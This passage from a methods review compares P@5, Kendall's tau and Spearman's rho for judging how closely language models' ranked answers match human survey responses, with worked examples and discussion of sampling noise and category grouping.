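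These correlations seem to pool answers from all the sentences. If so, a model's score depends on more than how well it orders the answers to each sentence. It also rises if the model gives high probabilities to the endings of predictable sentences and low ones to the many possible endings of vague sentences. To measure only how well a model orders the answers, a study of survey answers should calculate rho for each question and then average the results.

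Jacobs and colleagues (2024) and Jacobs and Grobol (2026) both found that models rank people's likely answers too low, and the earlier paper also found that models rank rare answers too high. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that ranks the same answers as people can't place their most common answer higher than they do, or their rarest lower. In the morning example, a random order of the eight activities would put both the shower and praying at 4.5 on average. Any model with a rho well below 1 will show some of this pattern, so the finding doesn't establish a separate bias against common answers.

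The sentence studies can't show whether the two kinds of score would rank models differently. The 2024 paper gives the 28% figure for only one model, but correlations for many. A larger model with a higher rho might also have put people's favourite answer first more often, or it might have improved only further down the list.

Researchers have used other scores for word associations, the recent task most similar to the 2018 game. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) gave three models 490 cue words, 100 times each, and measured how typical and how varied their first responses were. For "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", compared with 49% of replies from Mistral-7B, 31% from Llama-3.1-8B and 100% from Qwen-2.5-32B.

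Ties would make it hard to repeat the 2018 comparison on such data. Qwen would have a perfect top-answer score for "beach", because it gave what is almost certainly people's most common answer. But every other answer would tie at zero, so its rank correlation would depend heavily on how ties are handled. Mistral gave 17 different answers, which is enough to rank properly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that Qwen's answers were generally the most typical and the least varied, so ties would probably be a problem for many cues.

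### Scores that cover different things

Two scores sometimes seem to disagree only because they were calculated from different data. In Amouyal and colleagues' study of easily misread sentences, model size affected tau but hardly affected rho, because tau covered individual items and rho covered only the averages for six types of sentence. Both scores rose during the training of OLMo-7B, probably because its early versions didn't yet rank the six types in the same order as people. The study has no top-of-list score, and it ranks sentences by difficulty rather than answers by how common they are.

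In the 2026 sentence-completion study, Jacobs and Grobol also found that rho rose with model size while an overlap score hardly changed, going from 48.7% for a model with 70 million parameters to 49.8% for one with 2.8 billion. The overlap score compared word meanings rather than answers to a sentence. For a word such as "bee", it compared the 20 words closest in meaning among people's completions with the 20 closest among the model's. A model could improve at one task without improving at the other, so these results don't show that larger models improve the order of answers but not the top of the list.

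### How strong is the direct evidence?

A direct test requires both kinds of score for at least two models or methods on the same task. Three of the studies meet this requirement, and the table counts every comparable pair of models or methods in them. It uses rho for the student study and the numbers from the main text for the word game.

| Study | Options per ranking | Pairs compared | Same order on both scores | Opposite order | Tie on one score |
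|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 16 | 28 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Shen and colleagues | 3 to 10 | 30 | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, lettered options | 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, full text | 3 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The two scores give the same order for 70 of the 78 pairs. None of the seven reversals has a gap that is clearly larger than chance on both scores. Three of the reversals come from the full-text results, where the share of matching errors ranges only from 41.3% to 43.7% across the five models.

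The 78 pairs provide much less evidence than 78 separate experiments would, because many of them share the same models, methods and human answers. Many pairs also include a method that hardly works, such as the topic model in the word game, and almost any reasonable score would rank that method last.

The lists are the bigger limitation. The two scores can disagree most when there are many candidates and k is small, but no ranking in the table has more than 16 options. None of these comparisons uses answers that people gave in their own words, either. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of how P@5 and tau would behave in a survey with fifty answer categories.

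The sentence-completion data could help fill this gap. The human responses already exist, and so do Pythia models of many sizes. Calculating P@5 and tau for each model on each sentence would show whether the two scores rank the same models highest when people's answers are open-ended and the lists are long.

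## Can the choice of score change which group a model seems to resemble?

The choice of score can change which group a model seems to resemble, most easily when two groups give the same common answers in a different order. P@5 ignores that order, so it gives both groups the same score, while tau and rho can differ between them. P@5 is the better guide when the groups' common answers differ but the rest of their rankings are alike. The best direct test on real groups compared three models with speakers of four languages. The best-matched group depended on the kind of score in 7 of 12 cases, though most of the gaps were small.

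### Two groups with the same top five

Suppose each person in a second group of 100 names one thing that people do before leaving for work. The group gives the same eight answers as the first group, but its most common answer is coffee instead of the shower.

| Answer | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| shower | 40 | 8 |
| breakfast | 25 | 25 |
| get dressed | 12 | 10 |
| find keys | 9 | 14 |
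| make coffee | 6 | 35 |
| feed the pet | 4 | 4 |
| say goodbye | 3 | 3 |
| pray | 1 | 1 |

The three models from the earlier example score as follows against each group:

| | P@5, first group | P@5, second group | Tau, first group | Tau, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Model 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

Each model resembles both groups equally by P@5, but by tau, Models 1 and 3 are much closer to the first group and Model 2 is much closer to the second. Rho shows the same pattern. Model 1 has a rho of 1.0 with the first group and 0.60 with the second, while Model 2 has 0.52 and 0.93.

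Every model gets the same P@5 for two groups that share the same top five answers, so P@5 cannot separate these groups. A smaller k can help. Model 1's precision at 1 is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, and Model 2's is the reverse, but each of these scores depends on a single answer.

### Groups with different common answers

Tau can be less informative than P@5 when there are many candidates. With fifty candidates, swapping the top five answers with the next five leaves tau at 0.96 but lowers P@5 to 0. If two groups' rankings of snacks for preschool children differed in this way, a model that matched the first group's ranking exactly would have nearly the same tau for both groups. P@5 would be much more useful to anyone deciding whether to show the model's top five suggestions to the second group.

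Tau calculated only on the shared answers can be the same for two groups even when a model's answers overlap much more with one group's than the other's. A model that lists the first group's top five snacks could have a tau of 1 for both groups when only two of those snacks are in the second group's top five. Its P@5 would be 1.0 for the first group and 0.4 for the second.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests by demographic group

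Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models*, asked whose word choices language models share. They used the same 3,085 unfinished sentences as the later sentence-completion studies. Half of the respondents completed "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ..." with "cry", while the model's first two choices were "run" and "bark", perhaps because "whined" can also describe a dog.

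They divided 307 respondents into 16 groups by age, gender, education and race, and compared each group with 17 models of the time, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Their P@1 counts a model's first choice as correct if it is among the group's r most common answers, though the paper doesn't give the value of r. They also used reciprocal rank, which takes order into account but isn't a rank correlation. By their formula, it gives 1 for matching the group's most common answer, 1/2 for the second most common, and so on.

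RoBERTa-large, the best model overall, had a P@1 of 65.2% for its best-matched group and 58.4% for its worst. Across the 17 models, this gap ranged from 3.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The models tended to match young non-white men worst. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that they matched young white men best.

On both scores, RoBERTa-large was the best model and a small version of ELECTRA treated the groups least equally. The model that treated them most equally was GPT-2 XL on P@1 and a multilingual version of BERT on reciprocal rank, where its gap between groups was 3.0 points, compared with 3.2 for GPT-2 XL. But multilingual BERT's gap was small mainly because it did badly for every group. Its scores ran from 6.0 to 9.0, so its best-matched group scored 50% higher than its worst. For GPT-2 XL, with scores from 28.3 to 31.5, the difference was 11%.

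The study uses Kendall's tau to compare how two models rank the 16 groups, not how a model and a group rank answers. Those taus ranged from −0.2 to 0.7, so the models often differed in which groups they matched best. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) also uses tau to compare rankings of countries. A tau reported in a study of groups is evidence about the order of answers only if it was calculated on rankings of answers.

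Some of the gaps may come from small group sizes, since five groups had four members or fewer. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often individuals gave the most popular answer across all respondents. The group averages ranged from 58.1% to 75.4%, but the group with the lowest average had three members and the group with the highest had two. Among groups of at least ten, the averages ranged only from 62.0% to 68.6%.

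### The same test in four languages

Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022) also reported rank correlations in *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?* They took 100 sentences from European Parliament proceedings in English, Spanish, German and French, and removed the same word from each translation. In each language, 60 people, evenly divided between men and women and between native and non-native speakers, filled in ten sentences each. The paper tested three multilingual models, mBERT, XLM-R and mT5.

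The paper's P@5 behaves like a hit rate, the share of a group's individual answers that are among the model's first five words. Each group gave about 150 answers per language, or 1.5 per sentence, so if the score were the number of matches divided by five, it couldn't average much more than 30%, but XLM-R reached 39.3%.

With 1.5 answers per sentence, there is also almost nothing to rank within a sentence. The reported p-values are consistent with correlations calculated over all of a group's answers in a language at once, so tau has the same weakness here as the pooled correlations in the later sentence-completion studies.

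The table gives XLM-R's hit rate at 5, followed by its tau.

| Group | English | Spanish | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native men | 39.3%, 0.40 | 30.7%, 0.43 | 34.7%, 0.32 | 32.7%, 0.45 |
| Native women | 30.7%, 0.26 | 25.3%, 0.33 | 38.0%, 0.43 | 35.3%, 0.31 |
| Non-native men | 30.7%, 0.26 | 29.4%, 0.35 | 22.1%, 0.20 | 25.4%, 0.29 |
| Non-native women | 36.7%, 0.35 | 34.0%, 0.45 | 19.4%, 0.10 | 26.9%, 0.34 |

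For XLM-R, the two scores agree on the best-matched group in every language except French, where native women have the highest hit rate but native men have the highest tau. The difference in hits is only about four answers out of 150. The biggest gap in the table, between native and non-native women in German, is large on both scores and unlikely to be due to chance.

Across all three models and four languages, the hit rate and tau give the same best-matched group in 5 of 12 cases. Picking a group at random would agree with tau in three cases on average. All but one of the disagreements involve mBERT or mT5, whose correlations were often close to zero, so tau gave little basis for choosing a group. Tau and rho agree in all 12 cases.

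Changing k mattered about as much as changing the kind of score. The best-matched group was the same at k = 1 and k = 5 in only six of the 12 cases. With XLM-R in Spanish, native women had the highest score at k = 1 and the lowest at k = 5. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard note that the models' bias toward native speakers shrank at k = 5, especially in English and Spanish. Most of these reversals are probably noise, so a small gap between groups on a single score is weak evidence that a model resembles one group more than another.

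### The same stereotypes in a different order

The groups in a comparison can also be people surveyed in different decades. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested which generation's stereotypes of African Americans are closest to those of language models. As in the stereotype study by Cao and colleagues, the answers are beliefs about a social group rather than its members' own answers.

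The human data come from surveys published in 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012, in which Americans chose from a list the five adjectives that best described African Americans. Without mentioning race, the researchers showed the models tweets in African American English or standard American English and had them complete sentences such as "A person who says ... tends to be". They then ranked 37 adjectives by how much more probable each was when the tweets were in African American English.

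Hofmann and colleagues had the models' full rankings, but most of the surveys published only the most common adjectives. Average precision suits this situation because it measures how high a long ranking places a short list of reference answers. It is the average of the precisions at each place in the model's ranking that holds a reference answer. In the morning example, Model 3 has people's top five in places 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. The precisions there are 1/1, 2/2, 3/3, 4/6 and 5/7, which average 0.88.

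Like P@5, average precision ignores the order of the reference answers, so Model 2 scores 1.0 for both groups of 100 people. Hofmann and colleagues wanted a model to score higher if it ranked people's first adjective first instead of fifth. They calculated average precision against people's top one, top two and so on up to top five adjectives, then averaged the five results, so people's first adjective counts in all five calculations and their fifth only in the last.

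This version does separate the two groups in the morning example. Model 1 scores 1.0 for the first group and 0.57 for the second, while Model 2 scores 0.54 and 0.93.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the preprint of the study, gives this agreement score for each model and survey. It also lists each model's top five adjectives, which are enough to calculate P@5. The table shows P@5 first, then the agreement score.

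| Model | 1933 | 1951 | 1969 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.6, 0.324 | 0.6, 0.300 | 0.4, 0.251 | 0, 0.218 |
| RoBERTa | 0.6, 0.329 | 0.6, 0.268 | 0.4, 0.199 | 0, 0.186 |
| T5 | 0.6, 0.376 | 0.6, 0.298 | 0.4, 0.244 | 0, 0.191 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.2, 0.466 | 0.2, 0.297 | 0.2, 0.272 | 0.2, 0.230 |

For the first three models, both scores show more agreement with the older surveys than with the 2012 survey. A random order of the adjectives would average an agreement score of 0.162.

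Each model gets the same P@5 for 1933 and 1951 because both surveys have the same top five words: lazy, ignorant, musical, religious and stupid. Their order changed, with "musical" moving from third to first. All four models have a higher agreement score for 1933, and that difference comes entirely from the order of these five words.

The choice of score matters most for GPT-3.5. Its P@5 is 0.2 for every survey, so it seems to resemble no generation in particular, but its agreement score is clearly highest for 1933, because GPT-3.5 and the people surveyed that year both ranked "lazy" first. A model that ranks people's first adjective first gets an agreement score of at least 0.457, wherever it puts the other four. In 1951 people ranked "lazy" second, so a model that ranks it first is guaranteed only 0.257.

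These minimums are close to GPT-3.5's scores of 0.466 and 0.297. The match is only approximate, because the scores are averages over several prompts, but it suggests that one adjective accounts for most of GPT-3.5's agreement with the 1933 survey. It also explains why GPT-3.5 outscores GPT-2 on that survey even though it shares only one of people's top five adjectives and GPT-2 shares three.

GPT-4 isn't in the table because OpenAI's interface didn't return enough probabilities to calculate the agreement score. Its top five adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant", which gives a P@5 of 0.4 for 2012 and 0.2 for each earlier survey. The two adjectives it shares with 2012 are "loud" and "aggressive", and it has none of that survey's "loyal", "musical" and "religious", though its answers would look the most modern by P@5 alone.

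The prompt can matter even more than the choice of score. When the prompts named the race instead of using dialect, RoBERTa's agreement score was higher for 2012 (0.409) than for 1933 (0.131), the opposite of the trend in the table.

### Comparisons between countries

In *From Word to World*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in the United States, Britain, Oceania and China who had named the first words that came to mind for a cue such as "red". They used 881 cues that had responses from all four groups and cut the groups' lists to the same length. Because recall at k ignores order, they weighted each human answer by one divided by its rank in the group's list.

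When given no instruction about culture, both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B matched Americans best, followed by British people, people from Oceania and Chinese people. This order was the same at all four values of k tested (3, 5, 10 and 20). However, the choice of k did change which model scored higher on average across the groups. Qwen led at k = 3 (12.0 to 10.0), but Llama led at k = 20 (34.0 to 29.6).

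The weights don't fully solve the problem of groups that share a top five, because they depend on an answer's place in the group's list but not on its place within the model's first k. In the morning example, Models 1 and 2 would still get the same score for both groups at k = 5. At k = 3, Model 1 would score 0.67 for the first group and 0.35 for the second.

When two countries are almost equally close to a model, almost any change of score can reverse their order. In one set of results in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), a Llama model prompted in English is closest to Germany by squared difference (0.096, against 0.098 for Britain), but closest to Britain by Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of distance between distributions (1.66, against 1.67 for Germany). These results are therefore weak grounds for calling the model either German or British.

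### Does the model get the differences between groups right?

All of these comparisons score a model against one group at a time, so a model can do well on every one even if its answers don't reflect how the groups differ. Suppose someone asks a model to answer as the first group and then as the second, and both times it gives the ranking for all 200 people combined: breakfast, shower, coffee, keys, getting dressed, pet, goodbyes, praying. Its P@5 is 1.0 and its tau is 0.71 for both groups, but its answers miss the main difference between them, which is that one group mostly says "shower" and the other "coffee".

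*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tested directly for this kind of knowledge. It compared Mistral-7B with American opinion surveys for 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each question, Robbani ranked the groups by their actual opinions and by the opinions the model predicted for them, then calculated Spearman's rho between the two rankings.

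The average rho was 0.06 to 0.11, depending on the type of group, while sampling noise in the surveys would have allowed 0.81 to 0.86. The model hardly changed its answers when the prompt named a different group. In one example, people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the model's predictions for them differed by only 1.7.

Robbani also compared the model with a baseline that predicts each group's answers by averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question. For groups defined by age and party, the baseline's average distance from the true distribution was 0.133, compared with 0.300 for the model, even though the baseline has no information about what makes each group different.

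The model may still hold some information about the groups without using it. Robbani compared how similar the groups were in the model's internal representations with how similar their survey answers were. In the parts of the model where the two matched best, rho was as high as 0.63 for some types of group.

Here too, a top-five score and a rank correlation could give different impressions. With a more standard way of reading the representations, rho for groups defined by race and religion was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero. But for every type of group, including these, a group's five nearest neighbours in the model included about twice as many of its true five nearest as expected by chance.

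Giving a model more information about a group doesn't reliably improve agreement either. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) had five models predict how people with particular attributes would rate texts. Where naming attributes helped, naming one to three usually worked best, and naming all of them generally made agreement worse. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes.

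Both of these 2026 studies used fixed response options, but Robbani's test would also work for open-ended questions. A researcher could take one answer, such as making coffee, and rank many groups by the share of people who gave it. The model would then answer as each group, and tau or rho would measure how closely its ordering of the groups matches people's. Two groups are too few, because a model that knew nothing about either would order them correctly half the time.

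## How much of a score comes from sampling noise and from how answers are grouped?

Even a model that ranked people's answers in their true order of popularity would rarely get a perfect score, because a survey of 100 people gets part of that order wrong. In the morning example, such a model's tau would average about 0.87, and its P@5 would fall below 1 in at least a quarter of surveys. How answers are grouped into categories can matter even more. In one dataset, a different method of matching answers to categories reversed which of two models scored higher.

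### People's ranking is an estimate

If another 100 people said what they do before work, the counts would differ slightly. The table shows how often neighbouring answers would swap ranks in a new sample, assuming the first survey's shares exactly match the population's. The percentages come from a normal approximation that ignores ties.

| Neighbouring answers | Mentions | Chance of trading places |
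|---|---|---|
| shower and breakfast | 40 and 25 | 3% |
| breakfast and get dressed | 25 and 12 | 1% |
| get dressed and find keys | 12 and 9 | 26% |
| find keys and make coffee | 9 and 6 | 22% |
| make coffee and feed the pet | 6 and 4 | 26% |
| feed the pet and say goodbye | 4 and 3 | 35% |
| say goodbye and pray | 3 and 1 | 16% |

If n people respond and two answers have true shares p and q, the first answer's lead over the second averages n(p − q) mentions, with a standard deviation of √(n(p + q − (p − q)²)). Coffee leads the pet by 2 mentions on average, but the standard deviation is 3.2, so the pet often gets more mentions.

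Noise lowers a perfect model's P@5 only when it moves an answer into or out of the top five, as when the pet replaces coffee. It lowers tau mostly by reordering the least common answers. Pairs among the five least common answers make up only 10 of the 28 pairs, but about three-quarters of the reversed pairs in an average fresh sample.

The ranking of common answers can be uncertain too. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives an example from *Family Feud*, an American game show that surveys 100 people for each question. Asked for something to read besides books, 49 people named magazines and 43 named newspapers. Newspapers would come first in about 27% of fresh samples.

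Sampling noise falls slowly as a survey grows. A researcher would need about 670 respondents to reduce the chance of coffee and the pet swapping ranks to 5%, and about 1,900 to do the same for the pet and the goodbyes.

These calculations start from known shares, but a researcher has only the counts and must use them to estimate an answer's rank. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*, construct a range that contains an answer's true rank with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They test the answer against every other answer. The best rank in the range is one more than the number of answers that are significantly more common, and the worst is the total number of answers minus the number that are significantly rarer.

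Six people named coffee and four named the pet. A fair coin would give at least six heads in ten tosses 38% of the time, so the survey doesn't show that coffee is more common than the pet. Only the shower and breakfast are significantly more common than coffee, and no answer is significantly rarer, not even praying. Coffee's true rank could therefore be anything from third to eighth.

The same approach can list every answer that might belong in the true top five, and here that list contains all eight activities. The method is cautious because it combines many tests and allows only a small chance that any of them is wrong. Praying is very unlikely to be in the true top five, but a sample of 100 respondents is too small to show much about the lower half of the ranking.

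Bazylik and colleagues warn that normal approximations can work badly for rare answers. In survey data from Greater Melbourne, their exact method put the Green Party in fourth place, while a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, gave a range of third to seventh.

### Split-half reliability and the ceiling on a score

Researchers seldom have a second survey to compare with the first, but they can split the respondents at random into two halves and rank the answers from each. The correlation between the two rankings, averaged over many random splits, is the split-half reliability.

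Each half has fewer people than the full survey, so the halves agree less than two full surveys would. The Spearman-Brown correction estimates the full survey's reliability from the correlation r between the halves:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

The square root of that reliability is the ceiling, the average correlation that a perfect prediction would reach. The ceiling is higher than the reliability because the reliability compares two surveys that both have sampling noise, while a perfect prediction has none.

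In the morning example, two halves of 50 people would have an average tau of about 0.69. The correction raises this to 0.82 for two surveys of 100 people, and the square root of that, 0.90, is the estimate for a perfect model. A direct calculation, with the same normal approximation as before, gives 0.80 and 0.87. The formulas give slightly high estimates here because they were designed for ordinary correlations.

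Asking more questions doesn't raise a perfect model's expected score. Over 100 questions like this one, its average tau would vary less but would still be near 0.87. Noise affects comparisons between models less than comparisons with a perfect score, because all the models are scored against the same survey.

A more general version of the correction estimates how many people a study needs. *SCRIBE* (2026) used it for human ratings and found that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item for items shown out of context and 25 to 29 for items shown in context.

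*The Grounding Gap* (2026) used the split-half method on data that resemble answer counts. About 30 people had listed properties for each of 354 concepts, and the study calculated the percentage of properties in each category. The corrected reliability was about 0.92, which puts the ceiling at 0.96. Both figures are for ordinary correlations, which a few large categories can dominate, so a rank correlation on the same data could be lower.

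The ceiling on a model's score can be much higher than the score a person would get. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) compared scores for spoken fluency with the consensus of 80 trained raters. The consensus was so reliable that a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.99, but a single rater reached 0.62. A model at 0.8 would match the consensus better than a single rater but still be well below the ceiling.

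### A ranking that two halves of a survey barely share

A low correlation may come from a bad prediction, noise in the human data, or both. A preregistered study by Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (November 2026), has evidence on both causes. They tested whether a model can predict how people will respond to new survey questions. They ranked the questions, for example by how differently two groups answered them, rather than ranking the answers to each question.

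Before the 2026 Baltimore Area Survey began, researchers had GPT-4.1 answer 22 new questions as each of 1,271 people from the previous year's survey. The prompt included the person's profile and answers to 258 earlier questions. The researchers registered the predictions before 1,161 people took the new survey, then divided those respondents into random halves 1,000 times. The table shows Spearman's rho for each ranking of the questions. Its last column gives the agreement between halves after applying the Spearman-Brown correction and taking the square root.

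| Questions ranked by | Two halves of the people | Model and one half | Model and all the people | Ceiling for all the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| City and county residents' difference | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Black and White residents' difference | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Full-time workers' and unemployed people's difference | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
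| Conservatives' and liberals' difference | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

For city and county residents, the model predicts one half of the people almost as well as the other half does (0.82 versus 0.88). For political ideology, the two halves score only 0.35 against each other, and the model scores 0.08 against the full sample. Bafna and colleagues describe the human order for ideology as mostly noise, because conservatives and liberals differed by only 0.15 standard deviations on the average question. Many of the questions were about local matters such as windows and travel.

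Noise alone doesn't explain the model's result on ideology, though. A perfect prediction would average about 0.72 against the full sample, which is above the 95% interval for the model's score (−0.40 to 0.56), so the model probably did miss whatever order there was.

A model can exceed the agreement between two halves of the people, which Bafna and colleagues label a ceiling. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the 2024 survey scored 0.47 on ideology against one half, while the other half scored 0.35. They explain that this can happen because a prediction has no sampling noise of its own. The limit for a perfect prediction against one half is the square root of 0.35, or 0.59.

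Reliability also depends on the size of each group being compared, so even a survey with a thousand respondents can give a noisy ranking if one group is small. The employment comparison had 563 full-time workers but only 51 unemployed people, which may be why its two halves agreed at only 0.55.

### A second sample of people as a reference

Another way to judge a model's score is to give a second group of people the same test. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) did this with a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees rated 68 statements about their work. Each model answered as 100 of these people. Its score, out of 1, combined five comparisons, including how closely the answer distributions and the correlations between statements matched.

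A second sample of 100 employees scored 0.79 on average against the real answers of those 100 people, with scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.84 over 20 random draws. The best model, MiniMax M2.7, scored 0.84. Eight of the 47 text-generating models beat the average human sample.

On the answer distributions, the second human sample scored 0.99 and no language model scored above 0.90. On two other parts of the score, the human samples matched each other poorly (0.56 and 0.53), so a model could score higher than the second sample there. In the combined score, these noisy parts hid the models' clear weakness on the answer distributions, which the survey measured well. The combined score therefore doesn't show that these models answer more like people than people do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that with 100 people, it can't separate the best models from real respondents.

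For the morning question, too, a second survey of 100 people would have an average tau of 0.80 with the first, while a model with the true order would average 0.87. A model can therefore beat a second human sample by having less noise. The second sample is still a useful reference, especially for P@5, which has no equivalent of the Spearman-Brown correction.

### Noise on the model's side

A ranking built from repeated replies has sampling noise for the same reason a survey does. Suppose a model gives the eight morning activities exactly as often as people do. Ten replies would include only 4.4 different activities on average, too few to fill a top five. With 100 replies, coffee and the pet would be in the wrong order 26% of the time, as in the survey. With 1,000 replies, this would happen about 2% of the time.

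Studies often use small numbers of replies. When a model's probabilities were unavailable, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) estimated its answers on a five-point scale from 10 samples. Ten samples might be enough to find the most common of five options, but would be too few to rank dozens of open-ended answers well. Extra replies are usually much cheaper than extra respondents, so a study can remove most of the noise from sampling the model by collecting more replies.

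In their study of AI search services, Schulte and colleagues also ran the same prompts up to ten times and compared runs no more than 24 hours apart. The Jaccard index for the brands mentioned averaged between 0.33 and 0.48, depending on the topic. For cited sources, it was between 0.32 and 0.43. The index for sources was about as low when they compared consecutive days, so most of the day-to-day change was probably random variation in the answers. Some prompts need more repetitions than others, since some had an index above 0.8 and others stayed below 0.2.

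Split-half correlations can also be used to check how consistent models' results are. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text in a prompt affected models' accuracy on each question, using 20 trials with the text and 20 without. The results from two halves of the trials had an average correlation of 0.73 on one benchmark and 0.50 on another.

If both the human and model data are noisy, the ceiling on their correlation is lower. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates this ceiling as the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.80, for example, the ceiling would be 0.77.

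Repeating a prompt doesn't remove the effect of its wording, which changed many of the answers in Wigler and Tsfasman's study. A thousand replies to one prompt would give a precise ranking for that prompt, but another wording might produce a different ranking. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tried two prompt styles, one asking for a single answer and one for the probability of every option, and repeated its runs with two random seeds. Two seeds can show that results are unstable but are too few to estimate well how much they vary.

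The score also depends on how a researcher reads the model's output. Jev 1.13, one of the models in the Lithuanian study, returns a probability for each point on a rating scale. From the same probabilities, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė got a score of 0.68 when they rounded the average rating and 0.79 when they took the most probable rating. The first score would put Jev 27th among the text-generating models, and the second would put it fifth.

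Temperature has a more limited effect. As Jo points out, it can't reorder a list of single-token options, because it only makes their probabilities more or less even. If researchers read those probabilities directly, P@5 and tau stay the same at any temperature. If they sample replies instead, a low temperature produces more ties, because rare answers stop appearing.

Temperature can change the order of categories that contain several wordings. Suppose one category has a single wording with a probability of 0.30, and another has two wordings with probabilities of 0.20 each. The second category leads by 0.40 to 0.30. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which gives 0.09 for the first category and 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 for the second, so the first now leads. A study that samples free answers should therefore report the temperature even if it scores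 only the ranking.

### Splitting and merging categories

Suppose that, of the 40 people counted under "shower", 22 said they shower and 18 said they wash their face. If the researcher separates these answers, the top five are breakfast (25), shower (22), wash face (18), get dressed (12) and find keys (9). Breakfast is now first, and coffee is no longer in the top five.

The table shows what this does to the three models. Tau covers only the eight activities that the models ranked.

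| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P@5 before the split | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| P@5 after the split | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tau before the split | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Tau after the split | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Models 1 and 2 lose a fifth of their P@5 because of how face washing is grouped. Model 2's tau rises because it ranked breakfast above the shower, which is no longer an error under the new grouping.

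Splitting a category also adds sampling noise to the ranking. When 40 people said "shower" and 25 said "breakfast", breakfast would have overtaken shower in only 3% of fresh samples. With shower reduced to 22 by the split, the two would trade places in 33% of them. Finer categories record more detail about what people said but make the order less certain.

Merging can cause similar changes. If the researcher counts coffee as part of breakfast, the combined category has 31 mentions and the pet moves into fifth place. The candidate set also shrinks to seven, so the average P@5 of a random order rises from 0.625 to 0.71. None of these groupings is clearly wrong, and the best one depends on whether the person using the results cares about the difference between a shower and a quick wash.

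People usually agree more on how to group answers when the categories are already defined. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, two researchers sorted 5,072 German survey answers into 22 fixed categories, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.91. The language models did much worse, and only one that the researchers had trained on examples of their coding was accurate enough. The others undercounted some categories, and collecting more answers wouldn't fix that, because the models would make the same errors on those too.

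Creating the categories is harder. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5.4 each create categories for 903 open-ended answers from PhD students. They compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which checks whether each pair of answers is together in both groupings. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The index averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.35 for a question about improving students' finances to 0.85 for a final "anything else" question.

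Bergmann and colleagues describe this as close to typical human consistency, which they put at 0.68. But that figure comes from comparing each person's detailed categories with the same person's broader themes. Only one person grouped the answers to each question, so we can't tell from the study how well two people would have agreed.

### How ProtoQA scored answers

ProtoQA, the 2020 dataset that the morning question comes from, shows how much a score can depend on how answers are matched. Boratko and colleagues collected 9,762 *Family Feud* questions for training and wrote new test questions so that no model could have seen the answers. They collected answers to each of 154 new questions from 100 crowd workers in the United States.

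Two experts grouped the answers to each question separately and then settled on a final version. Their separate groupings had an average similarity of 83 out of 100. The researchers dropped any question whose eight largest categories covered fewer than 85 of the 100 answers, so most answers to the remaining questions fall into a few large groups. Surveys with more uncommon answers would probably be harder to score.

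Boratko and colleagues score a model by matching each answer on its list to a category or rejecting it. A matched answer earns one point for each respondent in its category, and each category counts only once. The five-answer score is the total for the first five answers, as a percentage of the most that five answers could earn. A second version of the score, closer to the game show, lets the model keep answering until it has given a set number of wrong answers.

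With the invented morning counts, five answers can earn at most 92 points. Models 1 and 2 both earn all 92. Model 3 earns 84, or 91%, though its P@5 is only 0.6. It loses 15 points by leaving out the keys and the coffee, but gains 7 for the pet and the goodbyes. Weighting by category size reduces the effect of the cutoff after fifth place, and of sampling noise there. The weighted score still doesn't depend on the order of the first five answers.

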